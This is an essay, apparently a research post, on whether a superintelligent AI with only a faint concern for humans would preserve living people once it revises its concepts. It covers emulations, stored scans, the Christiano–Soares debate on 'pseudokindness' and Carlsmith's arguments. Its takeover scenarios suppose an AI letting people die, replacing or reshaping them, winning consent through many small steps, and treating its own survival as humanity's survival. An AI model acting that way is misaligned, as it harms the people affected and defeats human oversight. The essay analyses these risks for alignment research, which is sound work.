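The AI has to do something, so if its concern for humans doesn't determine which reading it adopts, its other values will. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related point in an exchange with Christiano. He said that even an agent willing to spend a millionth or a trillionth of its resources on some goal may never do so if there is "something even better" close to that goal. He might pay $5 to have the preferences of all fish satisfied, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship, which he values more. He would still be spending the money on the fish, but perhaps not on what they wanted.

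In the model, the AI picks the outcome with the highest *A* + *wH*. Suppose its main goal is to calculate digits of pi, and it is choosing between leaving people as they are and altering them so that they enjoy calculating digits all day. Eight billion people who each did one operation per second would increase a star's 10⁴² operations per second by a fraction of only about 8×10⁻³³. If the alteration clearly loses half of *H* under the old value, then even with a weight of a trillionth, the AI would need to gain at least 5×10⁻¹³ in *A* to make up for it, so it leaves people alone. But if the old value leaves open whether altered people are just as good, and the AI gives both outcomes the full *H*, it will alter people for even one extra digit.

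Unlike an AI that cared only about pi, an AI that had learned from human data would probably have many preferences about people. It might have acquired a strong preference for being helpful, and where the meaning of "human" was open, it would lean towards people who constantly needed help. The commenter with the peaches has a similar worry, and lists "rewarding work for a personal assistant" among the odd things for which an AI might optimise the Earth. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that an AI's preferences would generally distort one another like this. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to change them. Similarly, people who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and few of them would feel that they had betrayed nature by doing so.

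The influence of stronger values needn't be harmful. A very curious AI might leave people free because it prefers people who surprise it. An AI that values keeping its word might choose the reading its makers had in mind when it made them promises. But if several readings are possible and the concern for humans has little weight, the outcome depends almost entirely on values that aren't about human welfare.

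None of this requires the AI to cheat. An agent that judges outcomes by its present values, which already exclude dolls, has no reason to declare a shelf of dolls to be "humans" because dolls take fewer resources, as a company might redefine "profit" to meet a target. The world with the dolls scores zero on *H* whatever the AI calls them. The AI will spare real people if doing so is worth the resources; otherwise it can let them die, and gains nothing by changing the definition. People redefine words in their own favour largely because they have to justify themselves to others or to their own consciences. An AI might pick up the same habit if its training rewarded convenient conclusions, but that would be a fault in its reasoning, not a consequence of the low weight.

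The low weight does affect how soon the AI decides that a question is open. It may take work to find out whether the old value settles a case, and the AI will stop looking once it expects to gain more by putting the effort elsewhere. With a weight of a half, it might go back over every record of its training before concluding that the old concept gave no answer about altered people. If the weight were a trillionth, and the AI were early in its growth with rivals close behind, it might check briefly, find nothing decisive and decide according to its main goals. This would not be a mistake by its own standards, even if a longer search would have found a clear answer.

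## Could concern for humans end up attached to copies, look-alikes or records?

When an AI translates its concern for humans into a new world model, something other than a living person, called a *substitute*, may satisfy that concern. A doll won't, because the AI's values exclude dolls whatever it calls them. But if the old concept of a human could be read in several ways and the AI settled on a loose reading, a program or a file might satisfy the concern as fully as a person would.

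| Substitute | Reading of "human" that admits it |
|---|---|
| Edited humans, for example people altered to enjoy calculating digits | A body with human ancestors, or a life continuous with that of somebody now alive |
| Human bodies kept alive without minds | A living organism of the species *Homo sapiens* |
| Beings designed to have human traits more strongly than people do | Whatever has the traits typical of humans |
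| Mental states copied and frozen at a happy moment | A state of mind of the kind humans have |
| Emulations, running programs that each reproduce the workings of a particular person's brain | A mind, whatever it runs on |
| Programs that imitate human writing and speech | Whatever behaves as people do |
| Stored brain scans | The information that distinguishes one person from another |
| A wider class of creatures | Any weak agent, or any mind that uses language |

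Some of these substitutes would be worse for people than others. An edited human is still alive, and might have wanted the edit. An AI that cared about a wider class of creatures would still care about people, though it would have fewer resources for each individual. The other substitutes could replace people altogether.

Emulations and stored scans could also use far less power than living people. Earth receives about 21 million watts of sunlight for each person alive. Bostrom's figures for the computing power of a brain and of a star imply that an emulation would need only about 38 watts, so each person's share of sunlight could run about half a million emulations. A stored scan needs almost no power. The gap would shrink if the AI kept people somewhere more compact, because a human body runs on about 100 watts, as Yudkowsky points out.

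### Taking "human" apart

Thane Ruthenis gave the most general argument for expecting substitutes, in an answer to a LessWrong question about whether AIs would be slightly nice to humans. He starts from the observation that niceness isn't a basic feature of reality, and he treats "human" the same way. An AI that reflects on such a concept can break it into simpler ones, and its concern will respond to some of these parts more than to others. If the AI can rebuild things at any level of detail, it will look for an arrangement of the parts that satisfies the concern at least as well and fits better with its other values. The result keeps whatever the AI liked about humans, but the rest could change so much that the result is completely alien to us and, by our standards, worthless.

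He compares this to a person who loves their country's culture but dislikes parts of it. If they could rewrite every detail, they would change a great deal, and others who loved the original might find the result abhorrent. Similarly, people who love dogs might like them to be prettier, more obedient and less messy, and some would be content with robots.

A reflecting AI could break its concept of "human" into parts, but it would also need a reason to do so. Its new model might keep "human" as a single concept because the concept is useful for prediction.

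Ruthenis attributes this to the AI's wish to satisfy its values better. That explanation works if the concern is for certain traits, and more of a trait is better. Suppose *H*, the AI's score for how well humans do, is 0.6 for ordinary people and would be 1 for beings designed to be as curious, funny and talkative as possible. If the AI gives *H* a weight of a trillionth, the improvement is worth up to 4×10⁻¹³ of its resources. If those resources are the Sun's output, this is about 150 trillion watts, nearly eight times the power humanity uses. So a weak concern could easily justify the resources needed for a redesign.

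Oliver Habryka, who took part in the same debate, expects something like this. He thinks an AI that extended consideration to human-like things would take an exaggerated ideal of a human as its standard, and he doubts he would call many such beings human. He suggests that for an AI trained on language, the ideal might be a mind much better than ours at producing internet text, though he calls this very speculative. Another commenter bet that such highly optimised beings would still be people in the ways he cares about, but even if he is right, that would not help the people they replaced.

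The step fails for other kinds of concern. If *H* only records whether humans exist, and ordinary people already score 1, the AI gains nothing by making anyone more human. It also gains nothing if *H* is about particular individuals, because a better version of somebody's brother is not their brother. Christiano makes a related distinction about cows. People have tastes in how cows look, which some highly optimised cow-shaped object might satisfy better than real cows do, but he thinks they also care a little about actual cows getting what they want.

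Ruthenis accepts that most people wouldn't take their friends apart and reassemble them more attractively, even with godlike power. But he considers friendship an unusual case, because people learned to care well for others through thousands of years of culture, during which people who were cared for badly pushed back. He expects that a Stone Age or medieval person with such power would have made their loved ones miserable. AI training involves much less pushback, so he expects an AI to care about humans the way people care about animals or cultures.

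This explains how people learned to treat their friends well, but not why they refuse to replace them. A Stone Age mother may have had terrible ideas about raising children, but she still wouldn't have swapped her baby for a healthier one. To resist substitution, an AI needs to care about particular individuals, which it could do without generations of moral refinement. It is hard to know whether training on human data would produce this kind of concern. Most of that data describes people the system will never deal with, often in general terms, but it also contains many stories about people who couldn't be replaced.

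Dogs are evidence for both sides. Over thousands of years, breeders turned wolves into animals that suited them, including pugs, many of which can hardly breathe. The breeders cared about a type of animal. But they changed dogs by choosing which ones would have puppies, and an owner who is attached to a dog rarely has it put down to replace it with a prettier one. An AI that cared about humans the way breeders cared about dogs might leave living people alone and redesign their descendants, if it were willing to wait generations.

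The analogies also don't show that the result would be worthless. A patriot who rewrote their country's culture would still end up with a culture, and probably one worth living in. How much the AI's version of people could differ from real ones depends on how many human features it cares about. An AI that had absorbed most of human writing might care about thousands, and a being with all of them would have to be a lot like a person. But one missing feature could ruin the result. If the AI cared about everything in a happy moment except that another moment should follow, it could fill the universe with copies of people's mental states, each frozen in bliss, as Ruthenis imagines in one of his examples.

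### A thousand emulations for the price of one person

A small case using de Blanc's translation map, φ, shows that concern for humans can become attached to a substitute without any such reflection. The map depends partly on matching the sensor readings that the two models predict.

Suppose the old model has only two states, "human present" and "no human", worth 1 and 0. The new model has four: a living person, an emulation, an imitation program and a stored scan. The AI's only sensor is a text channel, which either carries human-sounding messages or is silent. For simplicity, assume the AI's actions never turn one state into another, so only the sensor readings connect the old states to the new ones.

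In the old model, a human sends messages and the absence of a human means silence. The person, the emulation and the imitation program all send messages, so φ maps all three to "human present". The stored scan is silent, so φ maps it to "no human". The AI then values an imitation program exactly as much as a person. It knows that they are different, because its new model has a separate state for each, but its old values contain no preference between them because its old model had one state for both. It will therefore keep whichever of the three takes the fewest resources.

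Now add a sensor that detects human bodies. This already goes beyond de Blanc's method, which assumes that the sensors stay the same. In the old model, messages and bodies always occur together. An emulation sends messages and has no body, so one reading matches "human present" and the other matches "no human". If both sensors sometimes make errors, and do so equally often, the emulation resembles the two old states equally. Suppose φ therefore splits it half and half:

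| New state | Value with text only | Value with text and bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Living person | 1 | 1 |
| Emulation | 1 | 0.5 |
| Imitation program | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stored scan | 0 | 0 |

The living person now scores higher than an emulation, but the AI may still choose emulations. De Blanc assigns a utility to a state of the whole world and doesn't count the individuals in it. An AI concerned about humans might add up the values of separate beings, which is a second addition to his method. If it can run a thousand emulations with the resources needed to support one person, it compares a score of 500 with a score of 1 and chooses the emulations. If imitation programs need even fewer resources, it chooses those, since its sensor readings are the same for both kinds of program.

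Better sensors would lower the value φ gives an emulation relative to a person, but the drop would have to be large. With a thousand emulations for every person, the emulations have more total value unless φ gives each one less than a thousandth of a person's value. With half a million for every person, they would still have five times the total value if φ gave each one 1/100,000 of a person's value.

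Not adding up the values would avoid this problem, but the AI could then satisfy its concern completely by keeping one person alive. A safer rule for the people now alive would give each person a separate term that can't exceed 1. A thousand emulations of the same woman would then be worth 0.5 in total, while the woman herself would be worth 1. Her score would no longer depend on how easily the AI could copy her, but her survival would still depend on the resources needed to keep her alive.

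A language model is in some ways like the AI with the text channel, since it knows people mainly through what they've written. If its concern attached to whatever produces human-sounding text, a good imitation would satisfy it. The causal account of reference doesn't rule this out, because programs wrote some of the text that newer models train on, so "the same kind as whatever produced these" texts would cover machines as well as people.

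But text carries far more information than a sensor with two readings. It contains descriptions of births, hospitals and funerals, and long arguments about how people differ from chatbots. A model that learned to predict all this would very likely have a concept of a living human with a body, and could use it to tell a person from an imitation. The danger is that its concern might have become attached during training to a feature that both share, such as a style of conversation. Learning more about bodies later wouldn't necessarily change that.

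### Is an emulation the person?

No sensor could settle whether an emulation should have a value of 0, a half or 1, because that depends partly on what a person is. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli discusses two philosophical answers to that question and how they affect talk of human extinction. He observes that writers who warn that AI could kill "us" often don't explain whom the word includes.

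*Animalism* is the view that each of us is a biological organism. An organism persists as long as its internal organisation is continuous enough, even as its parts are replaced. An emulation has no metabolism and is not an organism, so on this view it can't be the person whose brain it reproduces. So if animalism is true, an AI that scanned everyone and destroyed their bodies would have caused human extinction, even if all the resulting emulations were running and happy.

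Animalism, though, would allow an AI's concern to attach to other substitutes. A body on life support that will never again think or feel is still a living organism. On one version of the view, even a corpse may still count as one of us, so an AI that adopted that version could satisfy its concern by preserving corpses.

On the *psychological approach*, each of us is a mind or self. Its supporters imagine surgeons moving your brain into another body, along with your memories and character. Many people think you would wake up in the new body. An emulation might then be you as well, depending on the version of the approach. Some versions require only that the right chain of causes connects later mental states to earlier ones, and an emulation could meet that condition. Others require the same brain. If minds can exist only in living tissue, an emulation would have no mind and so couldn't be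 you or anyone else.

An AI that stores a scan of you to run later could run it twice. Both programs would remember your childhood, but they would soon have different thoughts. They can't both be you, since they aren't the same as each other, and neither has a better claim to be you. Parfit concluded from cases like this that identity matters less than people think, and that we should care about psychological continuity. An AI that agreed with him could regard a restored scan as good enough. It might even accept the stored file, on the grounds that the person is only paused, though it would have to explain how a pause that never ends benefits them.

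Sauchelli shows that some people who worry about extinction already read "humanity" broadly. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who wants the word to include any new kinds of moral agents that we create. Hilary Greaves, another philosopher, doesn't think it would be a cause for concern in itself if our descendants evolved into a different species. Sauchelli also imagines an environment so damaged that people can survive only by replacing everything except their upper brains with machinery. An animalist would have to call this extinction, but Sauchelli suspects that many people who study extinction would not.

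It may be hard to exclude AIs from a reading broad enough to include such descendants. Sauchelli concludes that if minds depend on how a system functions rather than what it is made of, a superintelligent AI with the right kind of mental life could count as one of us. An AI that accepted this could satisfy a concern for the survival of humanity by keeping itself in existence, which it had reason to do anyway. Sauchelli doesn't defend any theory of what we are, and he doubts that any present AI system could be one of us, because he isn't convinced that digital systems can have the kind of consciousness that characterises people.

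Soares has said that most people he meets doubt that an uploaded copy would be them. He thinks most people would call it death if an AI's industry destroyed their bodies and something later ran a backup of their brains in a simulation. This is his impression from conversations, not from a survey. He was explaining why he tells people that everyone would die, though he conceded that leaving out such possibilities might mislead them. Yudkowsky has said that he sometimes mentions that an AI might store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later.

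An AI that wanted weak agents to get what they want would have to take these opinions into account, and the answers would depend on when it asked. Most living people would probably refuse to let an AI scan and destroy them. Their emulations would remember going to sleep and waking up, and many might report that they had survived. An AI that made the copies first and then asked them could get approval that the original people would have refused.

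### How sure must an AI be to keep living people?

Unlike these substitutes, living people satisfy almost every reading of "human". A healthy person is an organism, a mind, a source of human behaviour and an agent with wishes, and has human traits. The old concept of a human came from people like this, so a reading that excluded them would be a poor translation. An AI that isn't sure which reading is right can therefore satisfy nearly all of them by keeping people alive. It can also scan a living person later if it decides that scans are enough, whereas someone it rebuilt from a scan might not be the same person.

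How sure it has to be follows from the earlier formula *U* = *A* + *wH*. Suppose the AI can keep either living people or only their records. Keeping the people lowers *A* by *c*, the share of its resources this takes, and gives an *H* of 1 on every reading. Keeping records costs almost nothing and gives an *H* of 1 if records count and 0 if they don't. Let *q* be the AI's *credence* that only living people count, which means the probability it assigns to this. Keeping people then raises the expected value of *H* by *q*, so it is worthwhile if

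*q* · *w* > *c*, or *q* > *c* / *w*

Suppose the weight *w* is a trillionth and keeping people alive uses only the sunlight that falls on the Earth, about 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. If the Solar System is all the AI will ever have, *c*/*w* is 450. Its credence that records don't count can't be higher than 1, so it lets people die even if it is certain that they don't. If the AI can instead reach a galaxy of 10¹¹ stars as bright as the Sun, the same sunlight is 4.5×10⁻²¹ of its resources, and *c*/*w* falls to 4.5×10⁻⁹. It then keeps people alive even if it thinks there is only a one in 200 million chance that records don't count.

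The table adds some other costs. Those for delay use the earlier estimate of what an AI loses for each year that it waits.

| What keeping people costs | Share of the AI's resources | Credence needed, weight of a trillionth | Credence needed, weight of a billionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight, with one star | 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ | 450 (impossible) | 0.45 |
| Earth's sunlight, with 10¹¹ stars | 4.5×10⁻²¹ | 4.5×10⁻⁹ | 4.5×10⁻¹² |
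| Power for human bodies alone, with one star | 2.1×10⁻¹⁵ | 0.002 | 0.000002 |
| One day's delay | 5×10⁻¹³ | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| One month's delay | 1.5×10⁻¹¹ | 15 (impossible) | 0.015 |

The row for bodies uses Yudkowsky's figure of 800 billion watts for all of humanity. He mentions it to show that an AI could keep people alive without a large Solar System if it wanted to. The figure leaves out the energy lost in growing food. If crops turned 1% of the light they received into food, the credence needed at a weight of a trillionth would rise from 0.002 to about 0.2. People would also have to live in enclosed habitats.

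For an AI that can leave the Solar System, then, sunlight hardly matters, but delay and risk could each be decisive. People who have built one powerful AI could build another, and an AI that gives humans a weight of a trillionth won't keep them if that means even a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing everything to a rival. It could reduce that risk by taking away their computers, but doing this safely might also cause some delay. Making records could cause delay too, because the AI would have to scan eight billion brains. If it didn't yet have the technology, or if scanning everybody took longer than building around them, leaving people alone might be quicker.

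The rule also depends on how the AI values its resources and counts people. If its concern has a fixed size, *w* shrinks as its resources grow, and the ratio stays at 450 however many galaxies it can reach. The rule also requires that *H* never exceed 1. If the AI adds up separate beings without a limit, uncertainty about which beings count works against living people, because a thousand emulations that each have a 50% chance of counting are worth 500 people in expectation.

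Most of these difficulties disappear if the AI puts a weight of a billionth on humans. An AI confined to the Solar System spares people if it thinks there is at least a 45% chance that only living people count. For an AI that would lose a month by sparing them, a 1.5% chance is enough. Christiano made much the same point in his reply to Soares about stored brains. He thought the distinction between living people and stored copies mattered if an AI's kindness amounted to a trillionth, but that at a billionth people might not have to die at all.

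## How exact must the translation be for living people to do well?

An AI that keeps people alive could still treat them badly. People might merely survive, they might also be content, or they might get what they would want on reflection, if they had time to think and understood their options. A healthy prisoner survives, and a drug might make him content, but on reflection he would probably want neither the prison nor the drug.

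Christiano and Soares argued at length about how exact an AI's concern for people would have to be for things to go well. They disagreed partly because they had different standards in mind.

### More than a millionth

The argument began in the comments on an essay in which Soares claimed that a broad concern for all kinds of minds is a human value, and that AIs wouldn't acquire it automatically. Christiano accepted this narrow claim but objected to the suggestion that an AI would care so little about humans that it would use them for their atoms. By "kindness" he meant caring about whatever weak agents exist. He measured it by the share of an agent's resources that it would spend helping them get what they want.

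He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources this way. People kill cows only when it helps them achieve something else, and he doubts they would do it for an arbitrarily small gain. Their slight concern for what actual cows want means trying to understand a cow's preferences and not doing anything to the cow that it would regard as perverse if it understood.

Humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, so Christiano finds it odd to be confident that AIs will have a million times less kindness. He adds that a mind with many loosely related preferences has many chances to include a kind one. To put invented numbers on this, suppose an AI has *n* independent preferences of equal weight, each with a probability *p* of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is

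1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *n* is a million and *p* is one in a million, the chance is 63%. But if only one in a hundred kinds of kindness would be good for people, *p* is effectively 10⁻⁸ and the chance falls to 1%, so the chance depends heavily on how many kinds would be good for them.

Another participant pointed out that, by the same reasoning, an AI might have a slight preference for watching its enemies suffer. Christiano thinks spite is less likely, because an AI would gain little from it in training. He agreed that an AI could have preferences about humans that conflict with what humans want, and he puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

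### Many ways to satisfy a preference

Soares conceded that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in exactly the right way, living people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He called this disposition *pseudokindness* because he thought "kindness" carried too many associations. His main objection was that the term is underdefined, and that many ways of defining it lead to nothing good for living people.

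An AI that wanted to satisfy people's preferences might grant their wishes, and perhaps only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves with them. It might go by what people say they want, or by what their behaviour reveals. Or it might aim at their *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky's name for roughly what people would want if they knew more, were wiser and were more the people they wished to be. Soares thinks most people don't yet see why they should prefer that to having their present wishes granted. A baby is an even harder case, because an AI trying to satisfy the baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let it grow up.

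Soares accepts that an AI could work out which answers people would endorse, but he doubts that it would aim at them, since they are a small part of what "satisfying preferences" could mean. He also denies that humans are pseudokind. He guesses that if people met a young alien civilisation, they would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than fulfil its desires. His best guess was that an AI's version of caring would leave people dead, though he wasn't sure he would put this above 90%.

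### Asking before helping

Christiano replied that ordinary people who are trying to help other creatures try something else if those creatures dislike the proposed help. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total good, might go ahead with a plan that the beneficiaries regard as no better than murder, but he considers this unusual. Most people would ask first and drop the plan once they learned how the beneficiaries saw it. He therefore thinks it is misleading to describe this kind of help as a rare and narrow target.

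Soares answered that the creatures he had in mind wouldn't object. They have inconsistent preferences, endorse every step, and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start.

Suppose an AI offers a woman a treatment that makes her slightly calmer and slightly less fond of company. She accepts. The next dose is easier to accept, because she now has less company to miss. After a hundred doses she is a contented hermit, having agreed to each one. If the AI had asked her at the start whether she wanted to become a hermit, she would have said no. But if it always lets the original person veto the result, it may stop people from growing up, since many six-year-olds would reject the lives they will lead as adults. To tell growth from damage, the AI needs some idea of which changes people would approve of if they understood them, and Soares says it may lack this.

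Christiano thought this set the bar too high. He was asking whether the AI's help would be as bad as death in the eyes of those it helped, not whether the AI would extrapolate anyone's volition correctly. He said that attempts to respect somebody's preferences usually include some respect for autonomy, and that this should be enough to avoid killing everyone. The case of the woman who became a hermit is a real problem for anyone who wants people to get what they would want on reflection, but it has little bearing on whether people survive.

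Soares partly conceded, saying the conversation had moved him somewhat towards expecting that an AI with more or less random values would keep existing people around and warp them in some direction it preferred, rather than kill them. He thought the argument supported at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of this, and he wasn't sure where he would end up. He could see how "grant all their wishes within a budget" might be a simple, natural goal for a mind to acquire, but he was much more sceptical about "do right by them in an intuitively reasonable way". Christiano's own concession, about stored brains, applied only to an AI with a trillionth of kindness, not a billionth.

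Another participant asked why an AI that feared it would harm people by helping them couldn't leave them alone. This would avoid most of the difficult questions, but an AI would do it only if its concern for people included non-interference. Otherwise, if it could satisfy their preferences better by intervening, even a weight of a trillionth might justify using the resources to do so. The same weight might also justify redesigning people to have more human traits. A further participant suggested that pseudokindness is best understood as strict non-intervention to begin with, followed by rules about which outside influences are acceptable.

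### Spirits that make the plants grow

In the same debate, Habryka granted that an AI with roughly human abilities and a roughly human ontology might share the human idea of kindness. But he expected that idea to break down as the AI reflected, gained power and went through the changes of ontology that he thinks any AI will go through on its way to superintelligence. Christiano's definition relies on the words "existing", "weak", "agents" and "preferences", and Habryka suspects that he would find all four concepts confused if he understood the world better.

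He compared Christiano to someone from a pre-modern society who hears that future people will do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make the plants grow. This would sound callous to that person. But people today don't feel they have abandoned a value, because they no longer think in terms of gods. An AI might look back on its concern for human preferences in the same way.

Gods dropped out of people's world models because they don't exist. An AI that rebuilds its world model will still find eight billion bodies that eat, talk and defend themselves, so the concept of "existing humans" is much more likely to survive than the concept of "gods" was. The concept of "preferences" is less secure. If a better model of the brain contains many competing processes and nothing that corresponds to what a person wants overall, the AI will have to decide which of these processes to satisfy.

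One reply to Habryka was that agents don't knowingly put themselves through a process with a horrifying result, so an AI that started with any kindness would steer its own development towards something recognisably kind. Habryka answered that the result would horrify him but not the AI, because he doesn't share all the AI's assumptions about how to reflect. He added that the conclusions some utilitarians have reached by reflection already horrify him. Another participant thought that a concern for weak agents might influence how the AI revised its concepts, and that a nice person doesn't try to be as nice as possible anyway. The concern could influence the revision only if the AI consulted it, which is less likely if the concern accounts for a trillionth of what the AI wants.

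### Some of the right values, or a little of all of them

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, by Soares and Yudkowsky, distinguishes an AI that has only some human values from one that has all of them at a low weight. In *U* = *A* + *wH*, an AI with all human values at a low weight has the right *H* and a small *w*. If some of the values are missing, *H* is wrong, and a larger *w* doesn't help.

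Their example is an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty. It might work out the best possible day and repeat it forever. If it controlled a galaxy of 10¹¹ stars and gave this defective *H* half its resources, people would relive the same day across 50 billion stars. An AI that had the complete set of values at a weight of a billionth might give people only a hundred stars, but they could live well there. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example to show that an AI can be close to human values and still produce a terrible future. They don't consider it plausible, because engineers who could instil all the other values could almost surely stop the AI from acting before they had finished.

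The example assumes that the AI designs people's lives for them. An AI that wanted people to get what they want wouldn't need its own taste for novelty, because bored people would ask for something else. Yudkowsky and Soares accept a version of this point. They say an AI doesn't need a list of everything humans value if its goal can refer to humanity and to whatever humans are trying to do. But the AI would have to understand both "humanity" and "what humans are trying to do" in the right way, which they regard as far beyond present training methods.

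They also describe how a preference for "free people getting what they want" could go wrong. An AI might grant any wish, without safeguards, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might keep people apart to stop them killing each other and grant each of them limited wishes, and all but the most cautious would wreck their minds or lives with them. It might satisfy people's spite and desire for revenge along with their kinder wishes, including grudges they would have outgrown. Or it might move everyone into a simulation and stop intervening, and the first people to learn to control the simulation would rule it until the stars burned out.

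Yudkowsky and Soares present these as illustrations and don't expect an AI to acquire such a preference. They say in a footnote that they mostly wouldn't expect it to survive once the AI began to reflect on and modify itself, but the footnote contains no argument for this.

### Concepts learned early

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith mainly argues that disaster needn't follow even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that AIs trained by present methods will have strange, inhuman drives. Carlsmith, who joined the AI company Anthropic soon after writing the essay, finds their premise plausible but has some doubts about it, partly because AI training differs from evolution. Natural selection couldn't have made humans want to maximise their genetic fitness directly, because until recently no human had the concept. AIs begin their training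 on a vast amount of human writing, so they have to understand concepts like honesty and harmlessness early on. Carlsmith grants that an AI can understand a concept without caring about it, but he thinks a concept is more likely to shape an AI's motives if the AI has it before those motives form.

The argument gives us reason to think an AI's concern is more likely to start out attached to something like the ordinary concept of a human. It gives us much less reason to think the AI will keep that concept when it later rebuilds its world model. Carlsmith himself lists a change of ontology among the ways a safeguard could fail. For example, an AI's rule against lying might rely on its old picture of the world, and the AI might no longer see how the rule applies after adopting a new one. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he adds that AIs that use human-like concepts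 will face decisions very unlike the ones people are used to, so somebody will have to extend those concepts to new cases.

Carlsmith also asks how much error different kinds of motive can tolerate. A program that recognises cats can label most new photographs correctly even if its concept of a cat is imperfect. A program that tries to create the most cat-like image possible is more likely to go wrong, because it searches for extreme cases, where small mistakes in the concept matter most. An AI that merely rejects certain actions, such as killing people, is more like the first program, while an AI that tries to make the world as good as possible for humans is more like the second.

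He uses this distinction to defend AIs that follow instructions and have few opportunities to seize power. He accepts that a very powerful AI pursuing long-term goals would create a nearly worthless future by human standards unless it gave real weight to exactly the right thing. The AI with a weak concern for humans is closer to this case, since it answers to nobody. The distinction may still apply if the AI's concern limits how it treats people, but if that limit has a weight of a trillionth, even a slight competing reason outweighs it.

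"Nice" values, which include some concern for how things go by other people's standards, may be an exception to the rule that an AI's values must be exactly right. But in an appendix to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith sympathizes with the worry that niceness is also a narrow target, and that an AI that pursued it hard enough would need exactly the right kind. This is close to Soares's position, although Carlsmith thinks human niceness might offer some comfort.

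### How much each standard demands

Judging survival, contentment and reflection separately makes the examples in this dispute look quite different. These verdicts are rough and assume that the AI's concern is strong enough for it to give up whatever acting on that concern requires.

| What the AI does | Do people survive? | Are they content? | Would they want it on reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|
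| Grants any wish without safeguards | Until somebody wishes otherwise | Briefly | No |
| Separates people and grants limited wishes | Many do | Only the careful ones | Almost nobody would |
| Satisfies all present wishes, including vengeful ones | Most do | Some, at others' expense | No |
| Changes people to suit its own tastes | Yes | Perhaps completely | No |
| Leaves people alone | Unless they destroy themselves | About as much as now | In part, and they can keep working towards the rest |
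| Helps, but asks first and stops if they object | Yes | Probably | Perhaps, if no series of small steps misleads them |

Survival requires the least exact translation. The AI has to recognise living people as the objects of its concern and notice that they don't want to die, but the translation can be wrong about most other things. One participant in the debate remarked that almost any measure of what people want would capture their wish not to die.

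An AI can make people more content by giving them what they want or by changing what they want. Giving them what they want seems to require a more exact translation, because the AI has to know what pleases them. A rough translation that also allows the AI to change their wants could produce perfectly contented people whom nobody alive today would wish to become. Contentment is therefore good evidence of a good outcome only if the AI hasn't been changing people's wants.

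The idea of what people would want on reflection needs the most exact translation, and it may not have an exact answer. The answer could depend on the order in which a person considers the arguments, or on who explains them. Habryka expects that he would reject what many other humans arrived at by reflecting, so even a perfect translation of one person's idea of reflection might not satisfy another. An AI can avoid part of this problem by letting people reflect for themselves, as long as it doesn't do anything irreversible in the meantime.

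Most of the dispute between Christiano and Soares concerns what the AI values before any translation. If the AI originally cares about granting people's wishes, a flawless translation will preserve that concern, and people will still ruin themselves with their wishes. Whether the AI listens to objections also depends on its original values, and Carlsmith's argument about concepts learned early concerns those values too. Habryka's argument is mainly about translation, since he allows that the AI might begin with the human idea of kindness and lose it as its concepts change.

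The two problems overlap where the old value leaves a question open. Human writing contains many cases where what people ask for differs from what is good for them, such as smokers who want to quit and children who refuse medicine. An AI that learned the ordinary concept of helping from such cases would have some guidance about them, but much less about a person who agrees to a hundred small changes to her own mind, because nobody has ever been able to offer such changes.

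If the AI's concern for people included asking them before acting, it would have less to translate correctly. It would need to find living people in its new world model and recognise when they object, and they could then correct many of its other mistakes. But it would have to get those two things right before it changed anybody, since people it had altered to like the result wouldn't object.

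## What do present AI systems show about concepts and values that survive change?

Nobody seems to have tested the question directly by letting an AI with a weak concern for humans rebuild its own world model and then observing what it protects. The nearest evidence comes from studies of whether different models form similar concepts, what further training does to a concept, and how models rank humans against other things.

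### Do different models form the same concepts?

A neural network turns a picture or a sentence into a long list of numbers, its *representation* of that input. Comparing two networks' numbers directly is no use, because the networks may store the same concept in different places. Researchers can instead compare which inputs have similar representations in each network. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For a captioned photograph of a lighthouse, they would find the ten other photographs with the closest representations in a vision model, and the ten other captions with the closest representations in a language model. If three of those photographs are paired with three of those captions, the lighthouse scores 0.3. The score for the two models is the average over all the captioned pictures.

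Huh and colleagues found that better language models represented data more similarly to vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks also had representations more similar to each other's. They hypothesize that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, because the more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations work for all of them. If so, an AI might arrive at much the same concept of a human every time it rebuilt its world model, which Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents also suggests.

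But the highest score between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16. Chance would give about 0.01 with the 1,024 pairs tested, so the agreement is real, but the models still disagreed about more than eight in ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap is noise or a major difference.

Several papers in 2026 disputed what the scores show. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out that on some measures larger networks score as more alike even when they have nothing in common. To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that each picture had the wrong caption, recomputed the score many times, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. They then measured how strongly a language model's ability correlated with its similarity to vision models. The correction lowered the correlation from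 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares all the similarities at once, but left it near 0.85 for a measure based on nearest neighbours. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they represent as close together, but not in how far apart they represent things.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubted even that. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be any other car, because there is nothing closer. In a large one, the vision model finds cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make. The two models agree on broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

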